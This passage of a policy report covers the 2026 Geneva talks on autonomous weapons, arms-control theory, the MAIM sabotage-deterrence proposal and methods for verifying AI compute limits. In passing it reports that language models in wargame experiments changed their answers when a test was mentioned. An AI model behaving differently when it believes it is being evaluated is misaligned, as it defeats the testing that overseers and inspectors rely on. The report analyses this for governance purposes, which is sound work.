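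That last cut matters most for AI safety, because an agreed requirement for reliability and explainability would have given diplomats a reason to ask for evidence of both. Researchers measure reliability when they give a language model the same crisis five times and compare its answers, and interpretability researchers try to make models explainable. Although the report no longer mentions such evidence, armed forces will still need it to judge whether they can anticipate a weapon's effects.

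The definition of autonomous weapons became stronger. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record that it depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, by contrast, Anduril's Altius drones count as semi-autonomous because of a procedure their operator follows. On the chair's reading, they would seem to be autonomous weapons, because they can complete a mission without that procedure.

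Elsewhere the experts came close to American policy. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that military staff have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that picks its own targets from a general class still falls within the definition. The directive makes nearly the same distinction between a tank formation and a model of tank, so the Geneva text has the same problem when a formation scatters before the drones arrive.

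Türkiye's position shows that a state may concede little by joining a consensus. Its delegate accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new obligations and did not require constant human control of a weapon, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Austria took the opposite view. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing.

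### Counting the states in favour

Campaigners published several counts of support that are easy to confuse. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found 76 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, up from 46 at the end of 2025. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a majority of the convention's 128. The same project has recorded 130 states that have at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument. During the November conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating such an instrument or were open to it, according to Jurist.

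The majority in favour of a binding instrument is thinner among the states most active in the talks. Of the 26 countries that spoke most at the experts' March session, 13 favoured one, eight did not, and five had taken no position. Much of the year's growth in support came from group statements, including one by the African parties. A government that joins such a statement may care less about the outcome than one that sends lawyers to negotiate each paragraph.

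### Five days in November

The Seventh Review Conference began on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked its agenda. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Early in the week, a clear majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate one by 2028, and a dozen would have preferred to finish within a year.

The most detailed account of what followed is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work and favours a treaty, and for some of the closed sessions he relied on what delegates told him. By his account, the wording of the mandate changed as follows:

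| When | Proposed wording |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
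| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument. The group will then recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, Jurist reported.

Russia objected most openly. In September its delegate told the other parties that existing law already covered these weapons, that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. In November the delegation reportedly had no authority to accept negotiations of any kind. It rejected the word "negotiate" and apparently "prohibitions and restrictions" too. The United States argued for voluntary norms, and according to Løvold, both countries gradually weakened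 the text. American resistance had less influence on the final hours than Russia's, but it would probably have prevented a binding mandate even if Russia had relented.

Israel's role is less clear. In September, Lex International named Israel, the United States, Russia and India as key opponents of negotiations, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News. Israel spoke at least five times at the March session, but neither Løvold nor Jurist attributes any particular change in November to it.

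The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, one of the few AI safety organisations with a long record on these weapons, called the result "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years.

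The Swiss have a point, because the 2023 mandate called only for elements of an instrument, while the new one calls for the instrument itself within two years. But the states that cut the experts' report in September can veto any sentence of the new draft, and its legal status. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch had already said in March that Guterres's 2026 deadline for a treaty would realistically be missed.

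### The General Assembly as a way round the veto

Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. The obvious alternative is the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to four, and another in 2024 by 166 to three. These resolutions called for reports and consultations but did not limit any weapon.

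The Assembly has addressed the wider subject of military AI separately, in resolutions 79/239 (2024) and 80/58 (2025). The Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, sponsored both. RSIS therefore sees the UN process as a way of bringing the same ideas to more states, and rejects the idea that it drew support away from REAIM. Resolution 80/58 also called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026. No nuclear-armed state supported resolution 80/23 (2025), which covers AI in nuclear command.

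These resolutions are not binding, but a majority in the Assembly could open treaty negotiations without Russian or American consent. It did this for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way would probably be clearer than anything the CCW can produce by 2028. It could put pressure on governments that stayed out but would not oblige them to change their weapons.

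### Do any of these texts reach a language model?

As far as is publicly known, armed forces use frontier models for decision support. The Geneva definition covers only systems that can engage a target without human intervention, so it excludes a model that gives a commander a list of 40 suspected missile launchers to approve or reject one by one. The definition does not depend on how carefully the commander reviews them, so spending fifteen seconds on each launcher would count as intervention.

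The chair's reading could narrow this exclusion. Suppose the ranking software sends its list directly to a group of armed drones, and the commander's approval is a setting that someone can switch off. Together, the software and drones can then attack without the commander, and other governments could argue that they are an autonomous weapon even while the approval setting is on. An armed force could avoid this argument by keeping the software and the drones separate and having a person transfer the coordinates between them.

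Where the model runs should not matter under the December draft, as under the Pentagon's directive. A model that steers drones by radio from a data centre would be one of the "technological components" in the draft's definition.

*Pathways to Action* is the most relevant of the 2026 texts for ordinary decision support. It names such systems, says that they should not replace judgement, and lists fatigue as a factor to consider. To apply it, a defence ministry could set a minimum review time for each target or limit how many targets each officer reviews per shift. It could also require separate tests for each task it gives a language model. Nobody checks whether the 45 endorsing states take such steps, and the Pentagon has not promised to take them. The understanding between Trump and Xi that people should take part in military decisions made by AI might also apply, but it is too vague to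 test against a specific case.

### Limits in American law

Congress can bind the Pentagon without other countries' consent, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 goes further than the Geneva text in some respects. The bill would require a record of how a weapon chose its targets, which amounts to traceability, one of the properties that were removed from the experts' report in September. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, a subject the A Coruña text does not cover.

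The law Congress has already enacted for fiscal year 2026 is more modest. It requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the senior review for autonomous weapons but does not limit them. The Senate draft's rules on supervision and records likewise cover weapons, so they would not apply to a program that only recommends targets. The committee could extend the record-keeping duty to targeting software by changing a definition. Investigators could then find out what a model recommended before a strike and how long the officer took to approve it.

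## When states can agree to limit a military technology

Russia and the United States kept the Geneva talks from committing to binding rules on autonomous weapons, but rivals have sometimes agreed to limit weapons, even during the Cold War. Scholars of arms control have studied why states limited some military technologies but failed to limit most. If their theories are right, a language model that advises officers is among the hardest military technologies to limit, and states would do better to start with the large computing clusters where developers train such models.

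The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the field its starting point around 1960. As Fujimoto and Benz summarise it, war is not a zero-sum game, so even enemies can find arrangements that benefit both. Two countries that disagree about nearly everything may still want to avoid an accidental war, or to stop paying for weapons that only offset each other. In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control broadly, as military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive if it happens, or cheaper to prepare for.

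Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* explains Schelling's point that each side wants the best terms for itself, so two states may hold out even when both would gain from a deal. An agreement is easier to reach if each side can use it to pursue its own ends. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), supporters of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, used it to promote disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time.

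David Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while China and Russia want to overturn the status quo. But Schelling's argument does not require rivals to want the same kind of world. The Soviet Union was hostile to the United States and still signed several treaties with it. Trachtenberg's point is a better reason to insist on monitoring than to give up on agreements.

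### Enough transparency, but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring can expose a country's military weaknesses. Inspectors who check a military base for banned missiles, for example, also learn how to attack it. The paper argues that fear of cheating cannot fully explain why arms control is rare, because a country can prove that it is keeping an agreement by letting inspectors in.

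Their mathematical model has two countries. B might secretly build a weapon, and A tries to find out. If one leaves out the discount they apply to future gains, B keeps the agreement when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that B's secret programme succeeds before A next checks, and τ is the chance that A detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, G is what B would gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, since A finds out either through monitoring or when the weapon appears.

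In an invented example, S is 30, G is 100 and k is 1. If B has a 10% chance of success between checks, A needs to catch at least 22% of attempts. If B works faster and its chance rises to 20%, A needs to catch at least 54%. This makes limits on software harder to enforce, because an armed force can install software on thousands of machines in a short time.

To reach the necessary detection rate, A's inspectors may need so much access that A would be tempted to use what they learn to attack B, in which case B will refuse. An agreement that relies on inspections is therefore possible only if the access A needs to be reassured is no more than B can safely allow.

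Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in three different rivalries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured Washington, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without inspections. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

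These rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, though the trade-off did not cause all of it. The model also implies that if inspectors could learn only whether a country was cheating, a deal would be possible however tempting the weapon was. That gives engineers a reason to design checks that reveal as little else as possible.

### Telling military from civilian use

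The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain this with two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how countries develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert a civilian version to military use. When the two uses look alike, a country needs closer inspections to catch cheating. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, inspections expose more secrets, including commercial ones.

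| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects (long-range missiles after 1970) | Possible with limited inspections or none (warships) |
| Hard to tell apart | Possible with intrusive inspections (production of nuclear material) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, recent drones) |

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period. Long-range missiles show how a change in distinguishability can make an agreement possible. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground. American intelligence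 could now tell them apart, so the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

Satellites, by contrast, became harder to control as they took on more military and commercial jobs, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

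Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone as well. Their logic is convincing, but their data are not a direct test of it. The data cover only weapons and the platforms that carry them, and exclude components, technologies that merely improve a weapon, and means of production. Much military AI belongs to one of the excluded groups. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states had little reason to limit most of those technologies, so the absence of past agreements is weak evidence of what is possible. "AI" is also too broad a category, because a data centre and a drone pose different problems for an inspector.

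### Why states gave up gas but not submarines

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts at restraint from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties, and concludes that success depends on whether a limit is both desirable and feasible. A limit is desirable when states judge that the weapon's horror outweighs its military value, so a technology that is easy to monitor may still be too useful to give up. A limit is feasible when the rule is clear and states can obey it in practice and check whether others do. It also helps if few countries need to consent.

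Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but the states that have them consider them too valuable to abandon. Gas is useful too, since it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, but it rarely decides a war and the enemy can use it in return. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War but never against a power that could retaliate with it. The ban on lasers that blind people permanently has held partly because armies give up little by accepting it, as they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

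Submarines and bombers were too useful to ban, so states tried to limit which targets they could attack. Commanders found these limits impractical, and states abandoned them during the fighting. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a complete ban on a weapon usually works better than a complicated rule about using it. A ban such as "no gas" is easy to understand, and violations are easy to recognise.

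By that standard, the December 2025 draft from the CCW's expert group looks weak. It would permit most autonomous weapons and have states limit their targets, area and duration, much like the old submarine rules. The ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants, would be simpler. Scharre and Lamberth also found that an agreement's legal status made little or no difference to whether states kept it. States broke treaties on bombing and gas but complied with some informal agreements, such as the Australia Group's controls on exports that could help make chemical and biological weapons. The dispute over whether the CCW instrument will be binding may therefore matter less than how clearly it defines what is forbidden.

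*Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes how some supporters of binding nuclear treaties decided in the 1990s that voluntary transparency and practical cooperation could reduce shared dangers faster than binding treaties.

Nobody can measure a weapon's horribleness in advance, which weakens Scharre and Lamberth's account. They admit, for example, that it is unclear why permanent blindness is treated as worse than death. Poison may be taboo mainly because it has been taboo for more than 2,000 years. Their approach therefore explains past agreements better than it predicts which military uses of AI will come to seem intolerable.

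In 2019 Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, drew three lessons from the history of nuclear weapons. The first is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them. The second is that organised groups of experts can get arms control started, which is a reason for AI safety researchers to work with diplomats before governments are ready to negotiate. The third is that complicated systems tend to produce "normal accidents", failures that happen even without any unusual mistake. Maas expects many military AI systems to have such accidents, which makes promises of "meaningful human control" largely inadequate. States may find it easy to agree that an officer must approve each target, but the officer could still approve one that the software has misidentified.

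### Four technologies compared

Vaynman and Volpe place recent drones in the dead zone. The other ratings in this table apply their definitions to cases they did not classify.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Prospects for a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear warheads | High: no ordinary civilian use | Low | Best |
| Anti-personnel autonomous drones | Low: similar to civilian drones, with the autonomy in software | High | Poor |
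| Large AI training cluster | Low: easy to see, but its purpose is not | Medium: few sites, but many customers and valuable secrets | Modest, if the limit covers size |
| General-purpose model for decision support | Very low: the same model does civilian work | Very high | Worst |

**Nuclear warheads** are the easiest of the four to limit. They have one use, and armed forces keep them separate from most other equipment. Even so, New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. An agreement is possible when a technology is easy to limit, but governments still have to want one.

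**Anti-personnel autonomous drones** are harder to limit because a drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that a person steers. Scharre and Lamberth therefore suggest banning all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check. A ban on small armed drones would be easy to understand, but agreement on one has become less realistic since 2022. Small drones are now central to the war in Ukraine, and the Pentagon is setting up a command for autonomous warfare. A soldier can also turn a commercial drone into a weapon by attaching an explosive.

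**Large training clusters** are the most promising target for an agreement to limit military AI. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on producing nuclear material is easier to monitor than a ban on turning it into bombs, because production is slow and happens in a few big plants. Frontier models are also trained at a few large sites, while anyone with a copy of a finished model can put it to military use. Inspectors would struggle to prove that a cluster was training a civilian model, but they wouldn't need to if the agreement limited the size of clusters or training runs. The naval treaties between the world wars similarly limited tonnage.

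A limit on computing power would also restrict medicine, science and business, so states would give up more than they would by scrapping a few battleships. It would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. It would not affect existing models, some of which armed forces already use.

A general-purpose model for decision support has almost every property that makes arms control difficult. The same model may rank targets and write a supply officer's emails. To check how a staff uses it, an inspector would have to read classified prompts, which reveal what the staff knows and plans. For such technologies, which they place in a "dead zone" for arms control, Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules on behaviour instead of capabilities. These rules could work for autonomous ships, since other navies can see how close they come. They work badly for a model's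 advice, because an enemy sees the strike but not what the model recommended. The understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions has this weakness, so each government would have to keep it mainly for its own reasons, such as fear of its own software's mistakes.

### Deterring superintelligence by sabotage

Some people in AI safety have proposed relying on threats instead of a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published a strategy for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Its central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Fujimoto and Benz treat MAIM as a prominent example of arms control for military AI, although it would not require any state to sign an agreement.

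MAIM is supposed to work as follows:

1. A state starts a project that could lead to superintelligence. The likeliest route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.
2. A rival's intelligence services detect the project.
3. The rival concludes that it could not survive as an independent power if the project succeeded, or if the developer lost control of the result.
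4. The rival threatens sabotage and, if necessary, carries it out. It would begin covertly, for example by spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.
5. Each state expects this response to its own projects, so both hold back and become more willing to accept inspections.

The paper also recommends that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals become alarmed.

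Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that deterrence fails if states cannot see what their rivals are doing. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more, as American officials discovered when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheaply trained R1 model in January 2025. Progress may be too fast for spies to follow and may be spread over a dozen or more laboratories. Information that shows how advanced a project is can also help a rival copy it.

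Arnold worries that the United States might mistakenly attack China for stockpiling chips meant for an ordinary national cloud service, or might miss the one project that mattered. Each side knows that the other may panic, so each has a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks replied to the critics with his colleague Adam Khoja. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor information raises the risk of conflict but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. In their view, MAIM's transparency measures would improve matters. (The magazine that published both essays belongs to the debate too, since Hendrycks edits it and his organisation funds it.)

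This reply depends on whether states would sabotage each other's projects anyway. If they would, it is better that they discuss the rules first, but if they would not, a doctrine of attacking on uncertain evidence creates a new danger. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford complain that it is unclear whether the original strategy was a forecast or a recommendation, and they doubt the forecast.

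Deterrence usually needs a line that the other side knows not to cross. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argues that the lines in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are unclear and impossible to monitor. Recursive AI self-improvement might also last only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts give months or years. They also say that deterrence can work without exact thresholds. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. But vague thresholds are more dangerous when the triggering event is hard to see. Everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, whereas a laboratory that hands its research over to AI bit by bit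 gives no such signal, and its rival would have to decide when "AI-assisted" had become "fully autonomous".

**Escalation and the point of giving in.** Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raised what may be the most basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project loses it, but so does a state whose project a rival sabotages, so why give up? Suppose a project costs C, success would be worth V, and p is the chance that it survives sabotage. If there is no further punishment, racing pays whenever

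p × V > C.

If a government thinks superintelligence is worth 100 times what the project costs, the threat of sabotage will deter it only if sabotage works more than 99% of the time. Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could stop a determined rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop every project. Repeated sabotage would make racing more expensive, would force a state to divert money to security, and might lead it to choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack. A state that protected its project and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions, and others could then consider "sober next steps".

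Those steps could include bombing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, MAIM would depend on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Moving data centres away from cities would reduce civilian deaths, but it might also make a government more willing to bomb them. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), the deterrence scholar Erica Lonergan presents MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI and contrasts it with more cautious views.

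### Where the nuclear analogy fails

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could destroy the other without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks and Khoja say they drew the parallel for teaching purposes and that critics should not judge MAIM by nuclear standards. MAIM relies on attacking an AI project before it succeeds, and they compare this approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

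Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lacks much of what made nuclear deterrence stable. A country with nuclear-armed submarines could respond to uncertainty in a crisis with caution, because it could still retaliate after the worst attack. Under MAIM, a country that waits may lose its only chance to act, so uncertainty gives it a reason to hurry.

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, whom Fujimoto and Benz cite, named three more differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical facilities, while AI is digital. AI also changes so quickly that it may look quite different by the time negotiators finish. The second difference is smaller for training frontier models, which needs enormous data centres, than for copying or using a finished model.

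The inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja hope will follow from deterrence also face Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Many countries accepted inspectors in their nuclear plants because the inspections revealed little about their armed forces. A frontier data centre may hold models that a country's companies, intelligence agencies and armed forces all use. Under MAIM, its owner would have to let a rival inspect it while that rival openly reserves the right to sabotage it, and each inspection could help the rival choose what to attack.

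McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that some see the comparison with nuclear arms control as a distraction from what is new about AI. The comparison is still useful for limits on training, where there are sites to watch and equipment to count, but it is much less useful for limits on decision support. MAIM would not restrict decision support, since a state could give up superintelligence and still use today's models to rank its targets.

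## Verification and confidence-building for military AI

Verification means checking that the other party to an agreement is keeping it. Inspectors have done this for nuclear missiles by counting them and measuring their radiation. Researchers have proposed similar checks on the chips and data centres that developers use to train AI, but nobody has found a good way to check what an armed force does with a finished model. For military use, states have to rely mostly on confidence-building measures such as hotlines and notifications.

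### How inspectors told an SS-25 from an SS-20

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres and which the Soviet Union planned to station at some former SS-20 bases. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that the canister might conceal an SS-20, according to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a detailed account published by the Federation of American Scientists. By that account, the problem was narrower than Fujimoto and Benz suggest when they describe the two missiles as externally identical.

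The SS-25 carried one nuclear warhead and the SS-20 carried three. Warheads emit fast neutrons that a detector can pick up through the canister wall, so the two countries agreed on this procedure:

1. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured real SS-20s and SS-25s at two Soviet bases. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks.
2. At later inspections, the team measured only the outside of each canister. The escorts watched, and both sides recorded the data.
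3. If a reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile passed.
4. If it was not, the Soviets had to open the canister.
5. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

The 50% margin was narrow enough to distinguish one warhead from three. If the benchmark for an SS-25 was 100, any reading from 50 to 150 would pass, while three similar warheads would give a reading of around 300. Opening a canister at random guarded against a missile with enough shielding to fool the detector. If one canister in ten held such a missile, a single visit would have a 10% chance of exposing one, and ten visits would have about a 65% chance.

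*Radiation detection in treaty verification*, an abstract from Sandia National Laboratories, reports that the neutron count was the treaty's only verification provision dealing with the weapons' nuclear components. The Soviets could accept it partly because a count taken from outside the canister revealed little about the warhead's design. It therefore largely avoided the trade-off between reassurance and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

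### Why a model's weights have no signature

A model's weights are a long list of numbers stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it perfectly. The chips that run the model draw power in much the same way whether the task is military or civilian. An inspector therefore has nothing to measure that corresponds to the number of warheads in nuclear arms control.

An inspector could compute a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. A matching hash would prove that this is the model the country declared. It would not show what the model will do or whether the country has another one elsewhere, and even harmless retraining would change the hash.

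The inspector could instead ask the model a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with a benchmark. But in the wargame experiments, models' answers changed with the set-up and with any mention of a test, so there was no stable result to compare. Interpretability research might eventually let inspectors examine a model's internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that it cannot yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

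### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

Most verification proposals focus on computing hardware. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that for several years developers improved their models mainly by training them on more data with more computing power. That took scarce chips and a lot of energy, which regulators could track. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors have to account for everything that known data centres do and make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered stock of chips.

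| Method | What it could detect | Main weakness | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting and monitoring chips | A stock large enough for a forbidden training run | Smuggled chips and better algorithms | Records are possible now; chips that report their own use need development |
| Inspecting data centres | Undeclared work at a known site | Cannot tell whether declared work is allowed | Power meters exist; trusted network monitors are at the design stage |
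| Replaying training runs | False statements about a declared run | Misses runs that nobody declared | Research protocols |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Hidden sites, chips and projects | Patchy and sometimes wrong | Available now |

An agreement could set a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and require countries to account for all chips beyond it. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations for one training run, and a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but runs at 40% of its capacity. In 100 days, that chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so a forbidden run would take around 29,000 chips. That many chips are hard to hide. But if a better algorithm halves the computation needed, 14,500 chips can train an equally capable model in the same time without breaking the limit.

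This weakness is already serious. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had assumed much higher figures. A treaty with a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed these models, some of which were among the most capable of their time.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track and control AI hardware, does not cover consumer graphics chips or the legal and commercial obstacles. Some designs would have the hardware report on itself. In one, FlexHEG, a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and records how much computation the chip has done and on what data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also considers requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically before it can start. Nobody has built a prototype,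 and it is unclear what should happen if one of the parties does not respond.

Inspectors could compare a data centre's power use with the computing work its owner declares. A site with 20,000 chips that use 1.5 kilowatts each draws 30 megawatts at full load. If inspectors measure 30 megawatts but the declared work needs only 16,000 chips, the owner would have to explain the other six megawatts. Power readings reveal little about the work itself, which limits their value to inspectors but makes them easier for owners to accept.

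Network monitors would reveal more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would capture the traffic entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips in a way both sides could trust. Inspectors could later check that traffic against the owner's declarations. The design is schematic, and the paper leaves open which kinds of work an agreement should allow. Adding this equipment to existing clusters is easier than replacing every chip, but someone must still build it and convince two hostile governments that neither has tampered with it.

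To make a training run verifiable, a developer can save copies of the model's weights at intervals and record which data it used in between. An inspector then repeats some of these segments and checks that the results match the saved weights. If the developer has falsified 20 of 1,000 segments, an inspector who repeats 100 at random has about an 88% chance of picking at least one false segment, using a tenth of the original run's computation. Chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the two sides would need to agree on how large a difference to accept.

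Replaying a training run confirms how a developer trained a particular model. To rule out a second, secret run, the inspector must also know what all the other chips were doing, so the method works only in combination with the first two.

Data centres employ many people who could notice a violation, from researchers to cooling technicians. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests interviewing some of them as a spot check, and using intelligence gathering to find chips a government has acquired through unofficial channels. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes interviews and whistleblowers as critical to any agreement in the near future because they need no new technology.

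The 2025 treaty proposal also expects whistleblowers to come forward, since states would sign such a treaty only if fear of AI was already widespread. This is plausible for a civilian laboratory but less so for a secret military project, whose staff may believe their country needs it and could go to prison for talking.

A study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives some idea of how much a developer would let inspectors see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. This arrangement could be a model for a treaty under which inspectors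 would see confidential evidence but give governments only their conclusions. But Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and two rival powers would first have to find an inspector they both trusted.

### Limits on training and limits on military use

All these methods are better suited to verifying limits on training than limits on use, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, while a finished model can run on a few servers in a headquarters, or on one small computer if it is small enough.

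Suppose two countries promise not to let language models rank human targets. To check this, an inspector would have to find every copy of every model, see every prompt, and find out what officers did with the answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that verifying any claim about all uses of a model is hard, even with tight security around its development, and may require new or modified chips. An armed force would be reluctant to install such chips in its targeting systems. Even OpenAI, which has a contract with the Pentagon and staff with security clearances, may struggle to verify how the Pentagon uses its models.

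That paper also advises building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspections put fewer secrets at risk. This is sensible for limits on training, but inspectors would still have no access to the military sites where the AI is used. The paper also suggests training models to respect international agreements. A model that refused to help break a treaty would be useful against a disobedient unit, but it would do little against a government that wanted to cheat, because the government could train the refusals away.

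Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting the computing power that states devote specifically to military AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely linked to particular risks in military systems than in general ones, and call for experiments to test this. Such a limit might harm business and science less than a general one. But it would not cover general models that frontier developers train for civilian customers and armed forces later adopt. The Pentagon could stay within a strict limit on military training and still use Grok or ChatGPT to plan strikes.

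States could verify a few rules on how AI is used. For example, they could limit the computing power for running models as well as training them, which might stop a country from operating millions of AI agents at once. This limit would not affect a staff of 20 officers who use one model to choose targets.

### A limit that developers could game

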